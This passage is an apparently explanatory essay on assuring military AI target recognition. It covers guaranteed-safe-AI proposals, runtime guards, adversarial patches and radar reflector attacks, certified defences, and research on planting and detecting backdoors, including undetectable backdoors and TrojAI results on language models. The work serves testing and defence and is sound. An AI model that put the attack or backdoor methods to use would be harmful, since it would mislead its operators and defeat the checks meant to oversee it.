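The runway proof is a small example of a much more ambitious programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of safety-critical AI should provide quantitative guarantees based on three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks the system against both. In the taxiing case, the generator and the equations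 of motion make up the world model, and the specification is that the aircraft stays on the runway.

They argue against relying on tests alone because testers may miss a serious failure that a more skilful opponent then finds. They rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification holds in all possible worlds. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect, like the runway generator, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it follows soundly from the laws of physics.

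Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the situations that matter. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that a proof applies only to a model, and that nobody can describe or measure the physical world precisely enough for the guarantee to carry over to it. For example, he did not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, because predicting whether a virus is dangerous would mean simulating an entire human body. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and named Dickson's critique as one of the two most substantial.

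Ammann accepts that no model is a perfect copy of the world but argues that a model doesn't have to be. It can specify that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. If the model allows for everything that can really happen, a proof about the model also holds in reality. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to rule out infection. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts.

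Air defence often has no such safe side to err on. Patriot's missile criteria were similarly broad, and the Tornado met them. A DNA synthesiser can reject a harmless order without killing anyone, but a battery that holds fire may let a missile through, and one that fires too readily may kill a friendly crew.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer two further answers. One is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The other is that a guarantee can include the model's own unreliability. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

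(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose one camera image in 1,000 falls outside what the generator can produce. The guarantee is then about 90% for 100 images and 37% for 1,000. This is an honest way to state the result, but the guarantee still depends on measuring ε through field testing, which it was supposed to improve on.

Part of the dispute is about how much the programme promises. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he liked formal verification but thought many papers claimed too much for it. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the proposal allows for probabilities of harm and does not require a zero failure rate. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young is more critical, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical, but describes one of the supporting proofs as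 ongoing work.

In his reply, Ammann also narrows the programme's scope, describing the approach as best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Predicting how an enemy crew will hide a launcher is a problem of the second kind. The programme's defenders and critics disagree less on this point than the tone of the debate suggests.

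Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a version of this programme called Safeguarded AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the project because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections that now run over the internet, including those used by radar and air traffic control.

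In May 2026, Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved £18 million to verification tools and would focus first on cybersecurity. The programme had hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considered timely international agreement on this less likely. ARIA gives the pace of AI progress, not the critics' arguments, as a main reason for the changes. But software is also where a world model is easiest to get right, because engineers can write down exactly what a program should do. A verified firewall could prevent an intruder from altering a radar track on its way to a command post, but it would still let through a label that was wrong when it was sent.

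### Proving the guard instead of the network

With a runtime monitor, such as one that blocks the missile label on a published return route, engineers verify only the monitor and don't need a proof about the network. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, defends this approach in a comment on Ammann's reply. He would have a biosafety board list the permitted DNA sequences, rather than ask a computer to work out which are safe, and a gatekeeper would block all others.

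For a weapon, a guard of this kind could look like this, where x is the point of aim:

```
permit(x):
    if not (hold == OFF): return NO
    if not inside(x, authorised_area): return NO
    for k = 1 to n:
        if not (distance(x, site[k]) >= radius[k]): return NO
    return YES
```

The specification allows the guard to answer YES only if the weapons hold is off, x is inside the authorised area, and x is at least the required distance from every protected site on the list. The loop invariant is that, once the program has checked the first k sites, x is at least the required distance from each of them. The proof takes a few lines and covers every label and confidence score, because neither appears in the program. It remains valid when the developers retrain the network.

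The distance test is worded unusually to guard against the value "not a number", which also broke the loop that picks the top score. If the position calculation failed and returned that value, this test would refuse the shot, whereas a test that refused only when the distance was *less* than the radius would allow it.

The proof assumes that every firing command passes through the guard and that the position the guard receives is accurate to within a known margin, which engineers can add to each radius. It also assumes that the list is correct, since the guard will permit a strike on a school missing from the list. Finally, it assumes that the people in charge understand what lifting the hold will do. The standby setting on Patriot's launchers was a hold of this kind, and it failed in 2003 because the people in charge did not understand what would happen when they lifted it.

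Other monitors check for signs that the world model is wrong. In the design Ammann describes, the monitor compares incoming data with the model's predictions and switches the system to a more cautious mode if they differ too much. A related design, called simplex, pairs an advanced controller with a simple, reliable one. The system switches to the simple controller before the advanced one can reach a state from which the simple one could not recover. One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Ammann treats monitoring as a further layer of defence.

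On the runway, a monitor could compare each camera image with the nearest generated one and brake if the difference was too large. It would flag the wet runway at dusk, but it might miss a camera that had been knocked a few degrees out of line, because the pictures could look like normal views from a different position. For the same reason, a similar monitor would miss a launcher that looks like a bus. Braking is a safe response for an aircraft on the ground. If a command system responded by holding fire, that would be safe when the object was a bus, but not for people in the path of a missile when it was a launcher.

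A guard can catch some wrong labels by checking them against other measurements. If the network reports a ballistic missile and the radar measures a speed of 150 knots, a simple rule can reject the label. But suppose a school bus and a launcher stop at the same crossroads an hour apart, inside the authorised area and far from any protected site. The guard receives the same coordinates, hold status and list both times, so it must return the same result. To tell the two vehicles apart, it would have to process the image, and its proof would then need a definition of a launcher in pixels.

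## Adversarial patterns against aerial and radar target recognition

A guard that checks only coordinates can't distinguish a school bus from a launcher, so a command system has to rely on the network's label. An enemy can rarely edit the images inside that system but can easily cover, paint or surround a vehicle to try to change the label. Matt Turek of DARPA, the US military's research agency, described how a sticker designed for a particular algorithm might make it label a tank as a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

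An adversarial example is an input altered to cause a neural network to make an error. In published trials, printed patterns have hidden real cars from a detector. The evidence for radar comes entirely from simulation, and there is hardly any public evidence from military operations.

### Why small or local changes work

A label stays the same as long as its margin L, the lead of its score over the next highest, is positive. For a small change δ to an image x with n values,

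L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each g is a slope, the rate at which the margin changes as that one value changes. Together the slopes form the gradient. Training software already computes slopes of this kind to adjust the weights, and an attacker can use the same calculation to adjust the image.

If no value may change by more than ε, the margin falls most when every value moves by ε against its slope. It then falls by about ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. A large image has many slopes, so this sum can be large even when each slope is tiny. This is why, in the simple network with 3,072 inputs and weights of ±0.05, changing every value by one brightness level lowered the margin by as much as 0.60.

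A patch lowers the margin through the same sum, but with fewer and much larger changes. In that network, changing one value by half the brightness range lowers the margin by up to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Twelve such changes, which make up four pixels out of 1,024, can therefore remove a margin of 0.3.

In a deep network the slopes change with the image, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one. A printed pattern also has to work at unknown angles, in changing light and in the limited colours of a printer, so attackers look for one that succeeds on average over many simulated views.

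Calculating the slopes requires the network's weights. An attacker without them can design a pattern against a substitute network and hope that it also works on the real one.

### Printed patterns and cars seen from above

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran one of the first real-world trials of adversarial patterns in overhead images. They trained the YOLOv3 object detector to find cars from above and designed patterns against it with full knowledge of its weights. They printed the patterns, placed some on car roofs and others on the ground around the cars, and filmed three cars from a tall building about 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park.

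For every box it draws, the detector gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the box is to contain an object. Du and colleagues measured how far the patterns lowered this score, first by inserting them into stored images and then with the printed versions:

| Pattern | Fall in score, stored images | Fall in score, printed |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, street | 71% | 66–80% |
| Ground, street | 81% | 25% and 57% |
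| Roof, car park | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The printed roof patterns worked about as well on the street as in the stored images, but the ground pattern, which had looked stronger on the computer, became much weaker when printed. In the car park, the result depended heavily on the car. The comparison is rough because the figures for stored images average over many cars, while the printed ones come from only three.

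Lowering a car's detection score hides the car only if the score falls below the detector's reporting threshold. Suppose a car normally scores 0.9 and the detector reports everything above 0.5. The detector would still report the car after a 25% fall, to about 0.68, but not after a 49% fall, to about 0.46.

The trial was also small. Its 7,351 video frames amount to about five minutes of film at 25 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but a satellite is thousands of times farther away than their cameras were, and a pattern's fine detail may not be visible at that distance.

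*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) used the same street and detector design. The ground pattern again lowered scores the most in stored images, by 86%. The figures for printed patterns are taken from Du and colleagues, so they do not come from a second field trial. Woo and Lee suggest that a ground pattern loses its effect when the camera angle or the pattern's position relative to the car changes, whereas a roof pattern moves with the car. They conclude that tests on stored images alone are not enough to judge a detector's robustness.

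Woo and Lee's results also show why a test needs a random pattern as a control. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100% that reflects both how many cars a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct. It was 56% without a pattern, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with an optimised one. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to optimisation, but on this measure a random pattern alone accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. The detector's own scores support their explanation better, falling by 29% with the random pattern and 73% with the optimised one.

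The choice of measure matters again for patterns designed to withstand simulated rain, fog and snow. Woo and Lee conclude that designing for weather did not help the attacker, because these patterns lowered the scores less than patterns designed without it. However, the weather-designed patterns reduced average precision more in all six comparisons.

Both studies used civilian cars. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) tested patterns in scaled-down physical experiments, and its abstract reports that the patterns deceived aerial detectors. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of attacks on military object detection, calls for large military datasets that include physical patterns in operational settings, but acknowledges that such datasets would be difficult to produce.

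### Radar images of military vehicles

Researchers do have public radar images of military vehicles, in a collection called MSTAR. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, used it to study whether corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong radar echo, could make a classifier mislabel a vehicle. They calculated the echo the reflectors would produce and added it to the images. They mainly targeted AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, which labels 99.6% of test images correctly.

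The fooling rate is the share of correctly labelled images that get a wrong label once the reflectors are added. It depended strongly on what the attacker knew:

| Simulated attack | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| One reflector, exact viewing angle known | up to 99.2% |
| One reflector, viewing angle known to within 45° | 47.3% |
| Four reflectors, viewing angle unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, viewing angle unknown | 82.2% |
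| Four reflectors placed at random | 7.4% |

The researchers measured the 99.2% on the same images for which they had optimised the attack. Earlier studies also assumed a known viewing angle, so their high success rates may not carry over to an attacker who doesn't know where the radar will be. The random placement, which served as a control, suggests that the attack exploits a weakness in the network rather than merely adding bright spots.

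An attacker may not need the target network's weights. Reflector arrangements designed against AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, in 76.9% of cases. Arrangements designed against other networks often transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was harder to fool than the other targets.

Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a radar system. Their simulation leaves out radar shadows and signals that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. It also assumes that the attacker places every reflector precisely and has good estimates of the radar's technical characteristics. The loss from computer tests to field tests ranged from nothing to more than 60 percentage points for printed patterns and is unknown for radar.

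The fooling rate also counts a howitzer mistaken for a tank the same as one mistaken for a lorry, so a military test would need to report the full confusion matrix under adversarial attack.

According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which proposes a way of distorting radar images, effective attacks on such images often need more visible changes than attacks on photographs. This helps the defender only if someone who can interpret the image looks at it. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people rely on algorithms because they find radar images hard to read, so an attacker has less need to be subtle.

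### What a failed attack establishes

A successful attack, like a verifier's counterexample, proves that a weakness exists, at least under the conditions of the test. A failed attack shows only that the team did not find one with the access, methods and time it had.

After a developer adds a defence, an old attack may fail because the network has become robust, or only because the defence blocks that particular attack. Testers therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design after learning exactly how the defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that any proposal for a defence must include an attempt at an adaptive attack. If the developers later change the defence, the testers have to adapt the attack again.

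In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences. The defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks and reported that their methods held up. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each must be carefully adjusted to its target. A ministry therefore can't replace skilled testers with a standard set of attacks.

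When testers try several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting the best attack for each image rather than reporting only each attack's separate success rate. Suppose three attacks each fool a network on 30 of 100 images. An opponent who can choose among them succeeds on 30% of the images if all three attacks work on the same ones, but on 90% if each works on different ones. The separate rates are 30% in both cases.

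More recent defences against patches do better, but not reliably. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested eleven defences against 94 types of patch. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision under attack was 31%. With the defence NutNet it was 77% on average and 56% in the worst case, and with Zmask it was 57% on average but only 6% in the worst case. An opponent who knows the detector and can choose the patch will aim for the worst case. The tests involved detecting people, mostly in ordinary street photographs, so the percentages do not carry over directly to military vehicles.

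When Zheng and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences, they easily bypassed several. A defence called PAD remained fairly robust, but it took about 30 seconds per image. In trials with printed patches, it also performed worse than many other defences because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the image. If a defence of this kind removed launchers, it would hide them from the recognition system, which is what an attacker wants.

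Patches that looked like natural pictures were harder for the defences to remove, but they were weaker attacks. Without any defence, average precision stayed above 70% against them, compared with 34% to 44% against three more conspicuous types. Retraining on a wider range of patches improved three defences by about 15 points on average. One of them, Adyolo, rose from 8% to 38% against a type of patch missing from its training data, but still performed poorly.

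### Randomised smoothing

A certified defence is meant to end this contest between defence and attack by proving that no attack within stated limits can succeed. The verifiers in the 2026 competition prove local robustness by analysing a network's weights. With randomised smoothing, the system instead runs the network on many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and reports the most common label.

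Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change this method can withstand. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the most common label appears with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the reported label stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation.

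The proof rests on a worst case. Imagine a straight boundary between the images that the network labels "launcher" and all others, with the opponent moving the image directly towards it. If noisy copies land on the launcher side with probability p, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away. After a move of length d, the probability of "launcher" is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This stays above one half until d reaches R. Any other arrangement of the labels is at least as favourable to the defender.

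If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, with pixel values between 0 and 1, R is about 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. A change of length 0.5 would lower the probability of "launcher" to 91% at worst.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an opponent spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value changes by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is roughly three quarters of one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The same R would also allow an opponent to change a single colour value in one pixel from zero to its maximum, but this would use most of the allowed length.

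Smoothing needs no access to the weights, so it works with networks of any size or design. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues obtained a certified accuracy of 49% for changes to an image with a Euclidean length below 0.5. They reported that no other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet at the time.

The method is slow because the system has to estimate p by sampling. Establishing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 would require the network to give the same label to 688 noisy copies in a row, since 0.99⁶⁸⁸ is about 0.001. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small, known chance of error. The network must also recognise objects through the noise, and noise with σ = 0.5 may hide the details that distinguish a launcher from a lorry.

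Like other proofs of robustness, a smoothed classifier's certificate can apply to a wrong label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses this to measure an attack by the radius within which the classifier is certified to keep giving the wrong answer.

### Certificates for patches

A printed patch is far outside the radius in this example. Suppose it covers 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, and changes each of its 3,072 values by half the brightness range. The length of this change is

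0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7,

which is 24 times R. To certify the label against it with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 12. Noise that strong would be twelve times the whole range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything through it.

Basic smoothing is a poor fit because it allows the same length of change in every direction, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains. Researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes. A patch, however, changes a small part of the image without limit and leaves the rest unchanged.

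Patch-specific certificates rely on the patch's limited size. A defence can run the detector repeatedly with different parts of the image covered, so that at least one cover completely hides any patch up to a stated size. If the detector still finds the vehicle in the rest of the image for every possible position of the patch, no pattern on the patch can hide the vehicle. The proof doesn't depend on the pattern, so learning how the defence works doesn't help an opponent who stays within the assumed limits.

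Zheng and colleagues compared two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, with nine that offer no proof. With one patch in the scene and YOLOv3 as the detector, average precision was 32% without a defence, 69% with either certified defence and 87% with the best uncertified one, a gap of about 18 points between the last two. These figures come from one attack and do not measure the share of people for whom the guarantee held.

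Computing time is another drawback. ObjectSeeker goes through the possible positions of the patches, and the number of combinations grows quickly as patches are added. If one patch can be in any of 900 positions, two identical patches have about 400,000 combinations and three have about 121 million. Zheng and colleagues give no results for the certified defences with three patches.

A buyer also has to decide how many patches to allow for and how large they may be, which means making assumptions about the enemy. A certificate against one door-sized patch does not cover two patches, or a net over the whole launcher.

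### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. When it announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019, the agency said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. GARD was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack and better ways of testing those defences.

DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's public products, which are mainly tools for testers. They include a library of attacks and defences, a set of photographs of physical patches, training materials and a testbed called Armory. According to DARPA's 2021 description, researchers can use Armory to run a defence against known attacks and vary the scenario. This makes results repeatable, but a defence that withstands all the known attacks has not yet been tested against one designed to defeat it.

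GARD was due to end in the 2024 financial year, and the Pentagon requested no further money for 2025. By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Turek said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences, but DefenseScoop's report of his remarks includes no measured success rates.

The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers had demonstrated most attacks in laboratory conditions. DARPA's *SABER* states more strongly that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely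 unknown".

AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month planning stage for SABER, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises. In February, Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for the programme. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. As of early October 2026, public news about SABER appears to include plans and contracts but no test results.

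### Assessing the risk before deployment

An assessment starts with what the opponent knows and can access. Du and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the detector, partly because this is the worst case for the defender. It can also be realistic, such as when a supplier has built the system on a public model or the enemy has captured a copy. Testers who assume less access need a reason to believe the enemy's access is limited. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), SABER's red team will receive different amounts of information about the same system, so the programme can measure how much each level of access helps an attacker. An opponent with access to the training data may instead plant a backdoor, which requires different checks.

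The testers then exclude attacks that the enemy could not carry out. A pattern has to survive mud, rain and movement, remain visible to the sensor, and work on every sensor that could reveal the vehicle. DARPA's red team has to consider colour cameras and laser scanners on the ground vehicle and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. A printed sheet designed for a colour camera may do little to the thermal image.

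Next come field trials at different ranges, angles and light levels. In the printed-patch trials by Zheng and colleagues, average precision without a defence rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres, so the patches became less effective with distance. The defences did worst when the camera faced the patch at less than about 30 degrees from straight on. A single average would conceal such differences. The following invented figures give the share of passes on which a drone's detector misses a launcher:

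| Range | No pattern | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 5% | 15% | 70% |
| 1,000 m | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2,000 m | 30% | 35% | 38% |

At 500 metres the optimised pattern is a serious threat. At 2,000 metres it adds little, but the detector already misses nearly a third of launchers without it. Flying higher would therefore weaken the pattern's effect, but the drone would also miss more launchers that don't carry it. The optimised pattern's 49% average would not help a commander choose a height.

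The figures should refer to whole passes, because frames from the same pass are not independent. Suppose a pattern hides the launcher in 70% of frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of the launcher staying hidden for ten frames would be only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But the vehicle, the pattern and the light stay the same between frames, so a pattern that works in the first frame may well work in all ten.

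The effect on the mission depends on what the system does after a mistake. If a pattern changes a launcher's label to "bus", the screen still shows a box, and an officer who looks at the picture may notice a launcher covered in strange colours. If the pattern removes the box, nothing prompts the officer to look. Patches can also make a detector report nonexistent objects, which an enemy could use to draw fire onto decoys. A system that fires automatically would waste at least one missile on such a false target and could kill people nearby.

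Testers should report the risk that remains after these steps, along with the effort they put into the tests. For example, they might write, "In six weeks, four specialists with full access to the weights found no printed pattern that hid a launcher at 1,000 metres on more than 5% of passes." A commander can weigh that risk against the need for the system, and might restrict the system to certain ranges, require a second sensor or accept the risk. The result doesn't rule out that an enemy laboratory could find a more effective pattern in a year, and like any test result it applies only to the network and camera that the team tested.

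## Hidden triggers in trained networks: what a code audit can find

Anyone who trains a network or supplies data for it can build in a weakness, whereas an enemy who paints a pattern on a launcher has to find one that already exists. A built-in weakness, or backdoor, might make the network label a launcher as a lorry whenever a certain mark is on the vehicle's roof, and have no effect otherwise. A buyer worried about this will want someone to inspect the supplier's work, which for ordinary software mostly means reading the source code.

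### What the source code contains

The part of a classifier's code that produces the label can be very short:

```
x = pixels
for k = 1 to n-1:
    x = relu(W[k] * x + b[k])
score = W[n] * x + b[n]
label = name[position of the largest score]
```

These lines are the same before and after training, and they would be the same in a network that sorted cats from dogs. Only the weights W, the biases b and the list of names would differ. The weights and biases are in a separate file, which may hold millions of numbers. An auditor who reads the whole program learns how the network multiplies and adds, but not which vehicles it labels as launchers. GAO's investigators could find Patriot's clock error by reading the program because the error was in its instructions.

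In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about the decision rule, which the code does not contain. But a command system also has a lot of ordinary code around the network, which reads the sensor, prepares the training data, loads the weights and sends the label to the screen. An auditor can find faults there that make even a good network dangerous:

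- Wrong units: a network trained on distances in feet receives them in metres, so an aircraft 1,700 feet away appears to be 518 feet away.
- Swapped labels: two parts of the system number the classes differently.
- Missing checks: the camera fails and sends a blank image, and the program still displays a label.
- Unsafe defaults: if the settings file is missing, the program sets the minimum score for displaying "launcher" to zero.
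- Unlogged changes: an engineer can replace the weights without leaving a record.

An invented example shows how a labelling fault can get past other checks. Two contractors label 10,000 training pictures. The first types 1 for a launcher, 2 for a lorry and 3 for a bus. The second, who labels 2,000 pictures taken at night with a thermal camera, types 1 for a bus, 2 for a lorry and 3 for a launcher. The program that imports their work uses only the first contractor's numbers:

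```
name = {1: "launcher", 2: "lorry", 3: "bus"}
for each (picture, number) in annotations:
    store(picture, name[number])
```

The program that processes the pictures swaps the labels of buses and launchers in all the night pictures used for training. The developers' own test does not reveal this, because the program swapped the labels in the test pictures too. A network that learned perfectly from this data would score 100% on that test and would call every bus a launcher at night.

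An auditor who compared the program with both contractors' instructions could spot the mismatch in minutes. Reading the code alone would not reveal it, because the code is correct for the first contractor. Independent testers could also find the fault, but only if they took and labelled their own night pictures.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a fault that somebody is trying to keep hidden. If none of the test pictures contains the trigger, a backdoored network can produce exactly the same confusion matrix as one without a backdoor.

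Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that even additional testing can fail to reveal a backdoor. They consider a supplier who delivers a classifier and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the supplier can make the classifier give any chosen answer by changing any input very slightly. Their first result is that a supplier can backdoor any classifier so that a tester with only query access and no key cannot feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored versions differ.

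The second result gives the tester the weights and the training data as well. It covers two simple families of model, one called random Fourier features and the other consisting of ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. For any efficient test that examines a model and either raises an alarm or does not,

P(alarm, given a backdoored model) − P(alarm, given an honest model) ≈ 0.

If backdoored models can't be distinguished from honest ones, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest models will flag only about 1% of backdoored ones, so an alarm is not evidence of a backdoor. This can happen even if the supplier uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers used in training.

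A test is "efficient" here if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. Both results also assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. The first relies on the security of digital signatures, which authenticate software and messages, and the second on other problems that cryptographers and statisticians believe to be hard. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but a ministry can hardly count on its testers to break them.

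Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the second result extends to other popular training methods, including those for deep vision networks. They prove that a skilled supplier can hide a backdoor, but a careless one may leave traces. In their example, a loan applicant triggers the backdoor by changing the last digits of the amount requested. A launcher's crew would have to produce an equally precise change through a camera, in changing light, and the theorems do not establish that this is possible. An intruder who can alter digital radar tracks would not have that difficulty.

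Undetectable backdoors also limit what verifiers can certify. Suppose a training method always produces robust networks, and a supplier can plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them. A sound verifier would never certify the backdoored network as robust, because every input has a slightly altered copy that gets a different label. If the verifier were efficient and certified the honest networks, this difference would expose the supposedly undetectable backdoor. Therefore, no efficient and sound verifier can reliably certify even the honest networks that this method produces. However, a completed proof of local robustness for a given picture does rule out any backdoor that works through changes to that picture within the size the proof covers.

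An attacker who can only add wrongly labelled examples to the training data has less power than a supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the hidden rule affects training only through the labels. These attacks work only if the network learns the rule from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

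Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together, but both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn. The defender also needs examples of triggered inputs, and a ministry will usually have none before the first attack, so the argument is more useful for an investigation afterwards.

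### TrojAI: searching for planted backdoors

Most attackers may be less capable than the theorems allow. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the TrojAI programme to test how well detectors find backdoors planted by known methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results.

The programme began in 2020. In each round, testers trained a collection of networks for one task and planted backdoors in some of them. One collection consisted of 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half with a backdoor. Research teams received sample networks, labelled as clean or backdoored, and used them to build a detector. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the detector on networks the teams had never seen. For each network, the detector had to estimate the probability of a backdoor.

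The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the network. It is fast, but it became much less effective as networks grew. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably forces one particular answer. It takes far more computing power and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

Reese and colleagues report a score called AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored network above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. In five rounds with image classifiers, the best trigger-inversion detectors scored between 0.86 and 0.93. The best scores were 0.96 in a round with object detectors and 1.00 in one with language models, but only 0.71 for networks that recognise malicious computer traffic. The share of backdoored networks a detector finds depends on how many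 false alarms the user accepts, so an AUC of 0.9 does not mean that it finds 90% of them.

These scores come from networks much like the samples the teams had used to develop their detectors. The testers also tested each detector from three image-classification rounds on the networks from the other two rounds. One team's detector did well in its own round, in December 2020, but poorly on the other two. Another team's later detectors worked on a wider range of networks, so experience helped. But all these networks were image classifiers from the same programme, and a supplier's network could differ from them much more.

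Weaker triggers also caused trouble. In the language-model round, the official test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four detectors scored perfectly. On a set that included 12 networks with less reliable triggers, performance varied widely and at worst was close to guessing. The results were better in an earlier round with networks that answer questions about a text, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. This matters for command systems because an enemy with a hundred launchers might be satisfied with a trigger that hides half of them.

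The detectors also flagged networks that nobody had tampered with. A network can learn a false shortcut in training, such as using grass to recognize cows, and an opponent can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Such an alarm wrongly suggests that the supplier tampered with the network, but a buyer would still want to know about the fault.

Engineers may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without damaging the network's normal performance as an unsolved problem. In one trial, a simple method that deletes weights left clean image classifiers only 51% accurate. Other methods did much less damage, but none could guarantee that the backdoor was gone.

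### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal values represent. If they succeeded fully, an auditor could read a network's decision rule somewhat as GAO read Patriot's code.

TrojAI's testers tried a simple version on 40 language models with planted backdoors. They recorded the models' internal values for inputs with and without the trigger, averaged each group, and used the difference between the averages to classify new inputs. This tool, called a linear probe, distinguished active backdoors from normal behaviour with an average AUC of 0.935. Signs of the backdoor were often clear by the fourth layer. But the testers needed to know the trigger to build the probe. A probe like this could help monitor a model for a known trigger, but the tests did not show that an auditor could discover an unknown one.

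Auditors also have to interpret what a tool finds. In a 2024 competition, teams reconstructed triggers from a backdoored image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each reconstruction from a list of eight options. With the method that TrojAI's testers entered, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised the texture of elephant skin, fewer than the one in eight expected from random guessing. An auditor who found the elephant-skin trigger might not know what to look for on a vehicle.

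Casper and colleagues argue that understanding a network's internals can provide evidence that a failure will not occur, which querying it alone cannot. They acknowledge that thorough analysis of large networks remains an open problem. Such analysis can currently supplement tests of a threat classifier but cannot replace them.

### Controlling how the network is made

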